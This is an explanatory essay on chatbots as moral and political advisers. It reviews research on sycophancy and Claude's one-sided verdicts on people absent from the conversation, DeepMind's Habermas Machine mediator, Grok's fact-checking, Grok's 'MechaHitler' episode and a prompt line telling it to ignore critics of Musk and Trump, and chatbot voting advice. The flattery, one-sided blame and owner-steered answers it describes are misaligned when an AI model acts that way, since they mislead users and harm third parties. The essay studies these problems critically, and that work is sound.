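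Actual harm is much harder to detect. The researchers looked for signs of it, such as a user regretting following advice, and found signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". In the December sample, the researchers detected no case in which a value judgement was actually distorted.

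That is weak evidence that none did. The method examines each conversation alone, so it would miss a user who ended a friendship on Claude's advice in December and regretted it in March. It would also miss anyone whose values had shifted without their noticing. A second collection, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, did contain some cases that the models classed as distorted value judgements.

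For all three kinds, users in that second collection approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than of conversations in general. Approval was well below average where a value judgement or action showed signs of having actually gone wrong, presumably because regret was one of those signs. But it was above average where users had taken on false beliefs, which suggests they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

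A thumbs-up doesn't show why someone approved. Some people may have enjoyed being told they were right, and others may have received good advice. The reason matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. They often do this with a preference model, a program that scores candidate answers by how much people would favour them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

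Flagged conversations also became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether users had become more willing to confide in it, or whether a different group of people had started leaving ratings.

### Verdicts on people who are not there

The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe ratings for value judgements. Most often, Claude had judged the character of someone, usually a person in the user's life. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told users "you must leave" or "block them". In another, which included legal disputes and conflicts at work, it divided the blame in percentages. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed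 back.

When a chatbot assigns someone a percentage of the blame, the figure depends on an unstated moral standard, as it did for the van driver, and here it also depends on evidence from only one side. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend read her messages and then ignored her for two days. Whether he wronged her depends on what he knew, what he intended and whether he had an excuse. His father may have gone into hospital that evening, which she can't report if she doesn't know it. Or she may have told him the week before to leave her alone when she was upset, and left that out without meaning to deceive.

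A chatbot could justifiably answer that he treated her badly, if this is the whole story, but not that he is a narcissist. More skill in moral reasoning would not justify the second answer, because the missing facts are about him. The chatbot could ask her what had happened that week, but even a careful answer would give only her side. Courts and employers hear both parties before finding fault largely because each party knows things that the other doesn't know or would rather not mention.

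The boyfriend has none of the protections of a formal process. He doesn't know the chatbot has given a verdict, so he can't correct the account behind it or ask for reasons, and nobody is accountable to him if it was wrong. He may learn only that the woman has blocked his number. She can still ignore the chatbot, but he has no comparable choice.

Sharma and colleagues also leave him out when they measure harm. They count a value judgement as distorted when it departs from the user's own values, which they think each person must discover for themselves. If the woman cares more about loyalty to herself than about fairness, a verdict could fit her values and still be unjust to him. The researchers leave the question of how users affect other people through AI to future work.

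### Being told you did nothing wrong

A one-sided account would do less damage if chatbots treated it with some suspicion. Researchers call the opposite tendency, telling users what they want to hear, "sycophancy", but they don't all measure the same thing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring it. Cheng and colleagues studied the kind most relevant to blame, in which a model endorses what the user did.

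One study took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied many of Delphi's situations, choosing only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven language models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a post by someone who had left rubbish in a park with no bins. The forum thought visitors should take their rubbish home, but models said, in effect, that hanging it on a tree was perfectly reasonable.

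The 51% figure alone can't show whether the models favoured the user or were unreliable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint, which has the same title, that they made the models choose between two verdicts, guilty or not. Choosing at random would also have cleared about half the writers, and the set left out posts where the forum had sided with the writer.

Their results on 3,027 general requests for advice are better evidence that models lean toward the user. Human replies, which came from Reddit users and professional columnists, endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it 48% more often. The researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027. They report that models also endorsed users more than people did when they counted the answers in other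 ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how endorsement affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the reverse.

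Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table gives the difference between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval:

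| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

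The replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person. In their letters, 75% of those who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsing ones. Endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Participants nevertheless rated endorsing replies as better and more trustworthy, and were more inclined to use the chatbot again after receiving them.

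These experiments compared telling people they were in the right with telling them they were in the wrong. There was no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which is a good reason to leave out a neutral group, but the size of the flattering effect remains unknown. They also measured intentions straight after the exchange and did not check whether anyone later apologised. In the live chats, only the participant's account was available, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

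Researchers also disagree about which humans to compare a chatbot with. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who questioned the use of highly rated online comments and expert responses as a baseline. In their published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect. They pointed out that people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

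### Advice with the reasons taken out

Chatbots usually give reasons for their advice, but people might follow it just as readily without reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in an online experiment in May 2023, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*.

They asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Before answering, each person read advice that ChatGPT had written, either for or against pushing. Some saw the recommendation with several sentences of argument and others saw the recommendation alone. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. This is the percentage who thought it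 right to push:

| Adviser named | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a painful choice and justify their answer afterwards. Later ratings fit this suspicion. Among people who took the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, but found the same words more plausible.

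If people generally take moral advice this way, a chatbot that explains itself at length may be no closer to an aid than Delphi, which gave two-word verdicts. But participants in the experiment had no stake in the answer and no chance to argue back. People might attend more closely to reasons when deciding something in their own lives, such as whether to forgive a brother. The reasons in the experiment were also short, and ChatGPT had produced them in December 2022, soon after its release. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the results, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side.

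In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) examined some of the same questions in four studies. In the first, participants faced nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone for the benefit of others. Advice to keep to a moral rule reliably made them more likely to do so, but advice to choose the best overall outcome had little effect. This fits poorly with the bridge experiment, where at least 70% approved of pushing when advised to, although most people who consider that dilemma reject pushing. Krügel and colleagues had no group that answered without advice, so they couldn't measure how much each recommendation changed people's judgments.

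Wolff's second study used twenty everyday dilemmas, and both selfish and altruistic advice changed what people chose. In the third, participants received advice from both an AI and a human. When the two conflicted, people chose based on what the advice recommended and how helpful they found it, with no general preference for either adviser. In the fourth, participants decided, received advice, and decided again. Many more of them changed their decision when the advice opposed it, especially in everyday cases. Across all four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advice.

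The fourth study is the most relevant to deference because its participants had already reached their own answers. Wolff interprets the pattern as a mental shortcut that saves effort. But sensible people also change their minds when they hear something they had overlooked, and a changed decision looks the same in either case.

Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. These ratings measure GPT-4o's reputation for moral expertise and, like Delphi's scores, can't establish that its advice was right. But one would expect a chatbot to have a good reputation before people begin to defer to it.

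### What friends do

People have long asked priests, grandmothers and columnists whether they were in the wrong. Sharma and colleagues accept that such deference can be harmless. Children defer to parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which another person leads. They judge deference by whether the person who defers ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values. By that test, the brother in Sliwa's inheritance case is not harmed.

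The experiments on influence give this defence some support. Wolff found that AI advice moved people about as much as human advice did, and attributing ChatGPT's words to a moral advisor made no significant difference in the bridge experiment. So anyone who objects to a chatbot's influence in itself should also object to a friend's. Friends also hear only one side, and they often take it. The people in Cheng's comparison were strangers and columnists who owed the writer no loyalty, whereas the friends of the man with the rubbish might well have told him not to worry.

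Refusing to give a verdict can also do harm. If a woman writes that her partner hits her and controls her money, and asks whether this is abuse, she needs to hear that it is. An answer that helps her explore her own values would serve her poorly. But if she repeatedly asked such questions and got direct answers, the conversation could count as moderate on the four-level scale, because the scale records who made the judgement, not whether it was right. Sharma and colleagues say that safety should come before empowerment for users in acute crisis.

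The defence is strongest where the chatbot is one adviser among several. A friend who has met the boyfriend can tell her that this doesn't sound like him, or that she said the same about the last one. Another friend may disagree. If the boyfriend asks the same chatbot about the same row, he may hear that she was at fault, and each of them then has what looks like an outside opinion in their favour.

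Most people know that their friends are biased towards them and allow for it. They seem less likely to do so with a chatbot. In Cheng's experiments, participants called the chatbot that endorsed their actions "objective" and "fair" about as often as the one that disapproved. Endorsement did more to convince participants that they were right, and to discourage them from making amends, when they thought their adviser was more objective.

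## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussion

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that helps people who disagree find common ground by drafting statements for them to vote on. Google DeepMind built it, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their summary held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Everyone in the group gives the machine a written opinion, so it has more than the one side of the story a chatbot gets when someone asks about a private quarrel. It is probably the most developed attempt to use AI to help a group deliberate without making the group's decision.

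### From opinions to a group statement

Groups of about five people consider three questions in an hour without talking to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, every member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually some reasons. A language model drafts sixteen possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one. The system repeats this process until it has several statements to show the group.

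The members then rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revised statement. Professional mediators also work this way, dealing with each party in private, and call it caucus mediation.

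The model that predicts rankings gives each statement a score for each member. The researchers broke earlier participants' rankings into pairs and trained the model on them. If a member's scores for two statements are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that she prefers the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

Suppose that Amina, Ben and Carla are discussing the voting age, and the system has drafted only three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would keep it at 18, and C would try 16 in local elections and then review the results. The model predicts these rankings:

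| | Amina | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | C | C | A |
| Third choice | B | A | B |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The system's voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time instead. Ben and Carla prefer C to A, and Amina and Carla prefer C to B, so C wins both comparisons by two votes to one. A statement that beats every other statement wins, so the winner is C, the local trial, although only Carla ranked it first.

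In larger groups, majority preferences can form a cycle. Seven people might prefer A to B by 5–2, B to C by 5–2, and C to A by 4–3. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's victory over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, and wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

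*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that at this stage the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. If the model wrongly predicts that Carla would rank A first and C second, A beats both other statements and wins. Carla may then never see the statement she would have chosen. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that such errors may more often affect people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting members see the predictions made about them and correct any mistakes.

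### What the experiments found

The researchers ran several experiments, each with new participants:

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, with three sets of participants | 1,692 | Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without members' critiques | 245 | Members ranked statements higher when the system had used their critiques |
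| Comparison with human mediators | 439 | Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time |
| Reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose, as it did in the full procedure |

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one person in each group of six, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. The system's statements were longer, which helped them, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but did not rate them significantly differently on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

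These human mediators were briefly trained members of the public who wrote a single draft and got no critiques. The 56% therefore shows that the system drafts somewhat better than such amateurs, but we can infer little from it about how the system compares with a skilled mediator running a meeting.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. In the full procedure, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of participants, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions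 and had stayed the same in 60%.

Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation increases agreement more than exposure to other views does. But those participants didn't talk to one another either, so the experiment can't show whether the machine works better than a conversation. When members preferred the human mediator's statement, their views converged about as much as when they preferred the machine's, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

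### Minority views

To test whether statements neglected the minority, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights are approximate because a written opinion's place on the scale accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

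People's views, by contrast, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. One reading is that the statements win dissenters over to the majority by making room for their views. A more charitable reading is that people concede a point more easily once a statement has acknowledged their objection. The results fit both. However, the researchers found that people who had seen more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority.

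The virtual citizens' assembly was the most realistic test. The Sortition Foundation, which helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction on five of these questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

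Separate groups might converge because the better argument won in each of them, or because one system's slant affected them all. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the side that statements favoured and the direction in which people moved. But that test had only about 125 data points, and it measured which side a statement took, not how persuasive it was. The possibility of a shared slant deserves more attention than it would with human mediators, because their biases differ from one group to the next, while a bias in a shared system would push every group the same way.

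All these data are from 2023, and the system uses two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. One, with 70 billion parameters, drafts statements, and the other, with 1.4 billion, predicts rankings. A newer model might draft better but would not necessarily represent people better. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024, to predict rankings from instructions alone, it did worse than the small model trained on people's actual rankings.

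A later trial with other models also suggests that agreement is a poor measure of representation. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three general-purpose models as mediators in Greek-language discussions of the United Nations' development goals. All three were effective at bringing people to a consensus, but ChatGPT 4.0's proposals were close to participants' initial views, while those from Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba tended to be further away. People may have accepted the more distant proposals because they were good compromises or because accepting was easier than objecting, and the rate of agreement can't show which.

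### What the members decide

Tessler and colleagues present the machine as support for a group's discussion. Their follow-up says that its statements are proposals, which members can criticise, refine, approve or reject, and that it is not meant to produce binding policies. The experiments divided the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which question to discuss | The researchers, from a list drafted by a language model |
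| Which opinions to put forward | The members |
| How to word the possible group statements | The system |
| Which statements the members see | The system, using predicted rankings |
| How to count the votes | The researchers |
| Which of those statements wins | The members |

The system has no practical authority, since nobody has to do what a statement proposes. But for each statement it showed the members, it discarded fifteen drafts they never saw. The final vote was between two statements the system had written, so a group that disliked both could say so only through its ratings and critiques. Organisers could easily fix much of this by publishing the discarded drafts and adding "neither" to the final vote.

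A statement's wording can matter even when members approve it. Suppose a group is split over closing a street to cars. "We support closing the street if deliveries can continue" and "We oppose closing the street unless deliveries can continue" set the same condition, but a council that reads the first will probably start planning the closure. Members can object in their critiques, but only if they notice the difference. Human mediators and the officials who draft referendum questions have the same power over wording, so this is more a reason to check the drafts than to ban the machine.

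The choice of question can matter more than anything that follows, as it can when a government writes a chatbot's prompt. The researchers wrote 175 sample questions and had a language model produce 10,000 more, which they cut to about 5,500, partly by removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that members of a democratic body should control its agenda. He notes that the samples asked about horoscopes but left out, for example, the regulation of large technology companies. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not really part of the machine, and that a group could use it to discuss a question of its own.

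He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, because it picks the statement with the highest total predicted approval. This objection better fits the 2022 forerunner, which could work that way. The 2024 system counts rankings, so a member who feels strongly gets no more weight than one who hardly cares. Members therefore gain less by exaggerating, though they could still misstate their opinions to influence the drafts.

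### Agreement without conversation

Palomo Hernández's main complaint is that members never argue with one another. They write and rate alone, in two rounds, while the system relates their views to one another. Ben can't ask Amina why she trusts 16-year-olds to vote, so he may endorse a statement that mentions her view without understanding it. Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement when they argue but did not treat reaching it as the goal, and called consensus "unattainable". Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce.

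In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues accept that the procedure loses some benefits of talking face to face, which can build trust, empathy and reciprocity. They add that a policy may be harder to carry out when the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. But they say privacy also has advantages, because people may write what they really think when nobody present can judge them. In surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure. Tessler and colleagues argue that experiments should test whether a good proposal needs personal contact.

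Their reply is more convincing when a group needs an agreed text than when it needs to repair a relationship, a difference they recognise. Two neighbours who have fallen out over a fence may gain more from an hour talking in person than from a well-drafted paragraph. But even for drafting, the experiments don't answer the objection, because the agreement score doesn't capture better understanding between people who still disagree, and self-reported learning is weak evidence of understanding.

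The objection that the machine must always produce agreement is easier to answer. A group statement can say that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that different instructions could make the system describe disagreements instead. A description of disagreements would often be more useful to a council, which needs to know what people will fight over.

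### The case for using it

The best argument for the machine is that most people now get no deliberation at all. A citizens' assembly is expensive and has room for few people, and confident speakers can dominate it. A poll includes many people but involves no discussion. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, and its voting rule counts every member's vote equally.

Tessler and colleagues illustrate the need with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, doctors and the public helped replace a system that many thought unfair to some groups, but this took twenty years. A mediator that could combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon might have shown early on where patients agreed, though it could not have settled how to weigh medical urgency against the years of life a transplant would add.

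The experiments used groups of up to five, so nobody has shown that the method works in large groups. Optimising for approval in a large group might produce bland statements, and few people could check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody had expressed. The researchers propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages so that people can inspect the statements along the way. If a minority were spread thinly across the tables, its view would reach the later stages only if the tables' statements included it.

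The machine also does not inform participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed, and if their opinions rest on a mistake, the group statement may repeat that mistake. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but the virtual assembly did not.

### Uses in public consultation

In 2025 the Habermas Machine was still experimental, and its designers said they did not intend to use it publicly. Other organisations have begun to use different technology for similar purposes. The think tank Demos describes one trial in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (2026). More than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed adult social care in three online sessions. The organisers then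 took their ideas back to other residents.

Unlike the Habermas Machine, the Camden trial let people talk to each other. Some of the conversation was audio-only, and several participants said they would have preferred to see one another. Demos concluded that video was key to building relationships, which gives some support to the view that private, written mediation leaves out something people value.

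Demos says the aim is to let more citizens help shape decisions. This is an advisory role, which deliberative bodies commonly have. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, DemocracyNext (2026) counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide, which governments and other organisations have used to inform their decisions. If a council promised in advance to adopt whatever statement won, the result would be binding, and the system's choice of drafts would limit what the council could do.

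*Habermolt* (2026) proposes reducing the members' part further by having AI representatives deliberate for them, because people using an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the Habermas Machine, predicted preferences only determine which statements people see. The people then vote, and without that vote nothing would reveal a wrong prediction.

There is some evidence that such predictions would err towards agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replayed their discussions with AI agents, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. In a comparison that used only answers people had submitted, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 or 44 percentage points depending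 on the type of model. About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while the agents almost always did, but a similar gap remained when Shao compared groups with matching participation. Unlike the logic puzzle, the question of the voting age may not have a right answer, so the gap may be a different size for political questions.

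## Chatbots asked to settle political disputes and recommend votes

Anyone on the social media platform X can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply to someone's post and usually get an answer within about a minute. Unlike advice on a private quarrel, the answer is visible to everyone reading the thread, and users don't vote on it the way groups vote on the Habermas Machine's statements. Some people also ask chatbots which party to vote for. In both uses, a company that no voter chose can influence what many people think about politics.

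### Fact-checks on request

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

Users also ask Grok to settle arguments. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to classify 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. About 38% involved politics. Requests to verify something made up 17.8%, and another 12.5% were "debate" prompts, such as "Who is right?", which ask for a verdict.

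To measure accuracy, Renault and his co-authors compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A September 2026 revision used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its agreement rates as 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the professionals. No system can agree with all the fact-checkers when they disagree among themselves, so these figures don't mean that Grok was wrong in four out of ten cases.

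Some errors are clear, though. In July 2025, Grok misidentified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. RTÉ reports that an Associated Press photographer had taken it in Gaza that month, and that users repeated Grok's claim and called for the picture to be labelled as misinformation.

Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Users chose which posts to question, so these ratings don't measure how accurate each party's posts are in general, but earlier work with professional fact-checkers and with crowds found the same pattern.

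The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the bots had about as large an effect on the accuracy of participants' beliefs as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. How much authority readers give Grok therefore depends partly on their party.

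Grok rarely declines to judge whether a post is true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and recovered Grok's answers on 24,439 posts. It called 40.0% of these posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0%, and declined on 2.1%. It named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. In another 59.8% it referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and in the rest it gave no evidence, so readers who want to contest an answer often have nothing specific to check. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the answers, and it agreed with human coders about three-quarters of the time.

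The best argument for Grok is that most of these posts would otherwise go unchecked. X also has Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections that appear under a post only if other volunteers rate them helpful. In Wack and Warren's sample, 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a visible note. The median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Community Notes also never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate, so it can't correct someone who wrongly doubts an accurate report. Grok can, and when it gave a true-or-false verdict, it judged about half of the posts true.

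### Whether the left or the right is more violent

In June 2025, a gunman killed the Democratic state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband. A few days later, an X user asked Grok, "since 2016 has the left or right been more violent?" According to Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*, Grok answered that data suggested right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Gizmodo quotes more of the answer, which added that left-wing violence was rising but often less lethal because it targeted property, and that definitions of violence vary. Musk replied publicly, "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He accused Grok of parroting the traditional media and said he was working on it.

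The question sounds factual, but answering it means settling several different issues:

| Part of the question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| How many people died in each attack? | Police and medical records |
| Did the attacker have a political motive? | Evidence about the attacker, and a rule for mixed motives |
| Does an attacker with confused views belong to the left or the right? | A choice of categories |
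| Does burning an empty shop count as violence? | A definition, which people dispute |
| Is the political right or left to blame for its attackers? | A moral standard for when a movement answers for people who share its views |

Suppose that in one year right-wing attackers kill ten people in five attacks, while left-wing rioters burn twenty empty buildings and kill nobody. The right is deadlier by any definition of violence. But the left has committed more violent incidents, 20 to 5, if arson counts as violence, and none if it doesn't. Anyone who reports either total has taken a position on whether arson counts, even if every incident included is real.

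The question in the last row of the table differs from the others because counting attacks can't answer it. A politician's speeches may be part of the cause of an attack, but blame also depends on what the politician said and could have foreseen. Most people who vote for the same party neither made those speeches nor could have foreseen the attack.

Grok's answer stayed close to the counts and mentioned the dispute over definitions, roughly as a careful human would have done. Musk called the whole answer objectively false, but the reporting supports Grok on the counts. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly since at least 2001.

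Fact-checkers also use judgement when they choose a label. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated using six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". If a senator quotes a correct crime figure but leaves out that crime fell the year after, two fact-checkers can agree on every number and still disagree about whether "mostly true" or "half true" is fair. This may be one reason the professionals in the Grok study agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

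### Changing the answers

Michigan Public reports that xAI's changes to Grok that summer followed several answers that had frustrated Musk and his supporters, including the one on political violence. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company blamed an outdated instruction in Grok's system prompt, the standing text that a developer supplies to the model with each conversation, for leading Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The order of events doesn't prove that the answer on violence caused the changes, but Musk had objected to a political answer, publicly promised to change the system that gave it, and had the power to do so.

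Such a change can be as small as one line. Earlier, in February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it (Fortune, 2025). Users could find the line because xAI lets them read the prompt.

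Reading a chatbot's prompt isn't always enough to explain its answers. The Decoder (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation on X, as it had before, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way that outsiders can't inspect.

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reproduces the prompt for a later version, Grok 4. The prompt instructs the model to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, the model may ignore the user's restriction and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". These instructions are sensible, but they don't specify which questions are subjective or what a non-partisan answer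 to them would be.

Owners may also have less control over their models' politics than they would like. PsyPost reports on a preprint that compared models' positions on ten polarising statements and found Grok not very different from GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, despite its "anti-woke" branding. Ten statements are too few to establish how much control owners have, and a company can change one answer it cares about without changing the model's overall positions.

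### Which party to vote for

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance, in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%.

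Security Management reported that the chatbots named D66, SP, VVD and PvdD much less often, and BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never. Dutch News describes the two leading parties as "hoovering up" voters. Any right-wing preference tended to lead to the PVV, and any left-wing one to GroenLinks-PvdA. A voter who leaned slightly right could therefore get a recommendation for a party well to the right of her.

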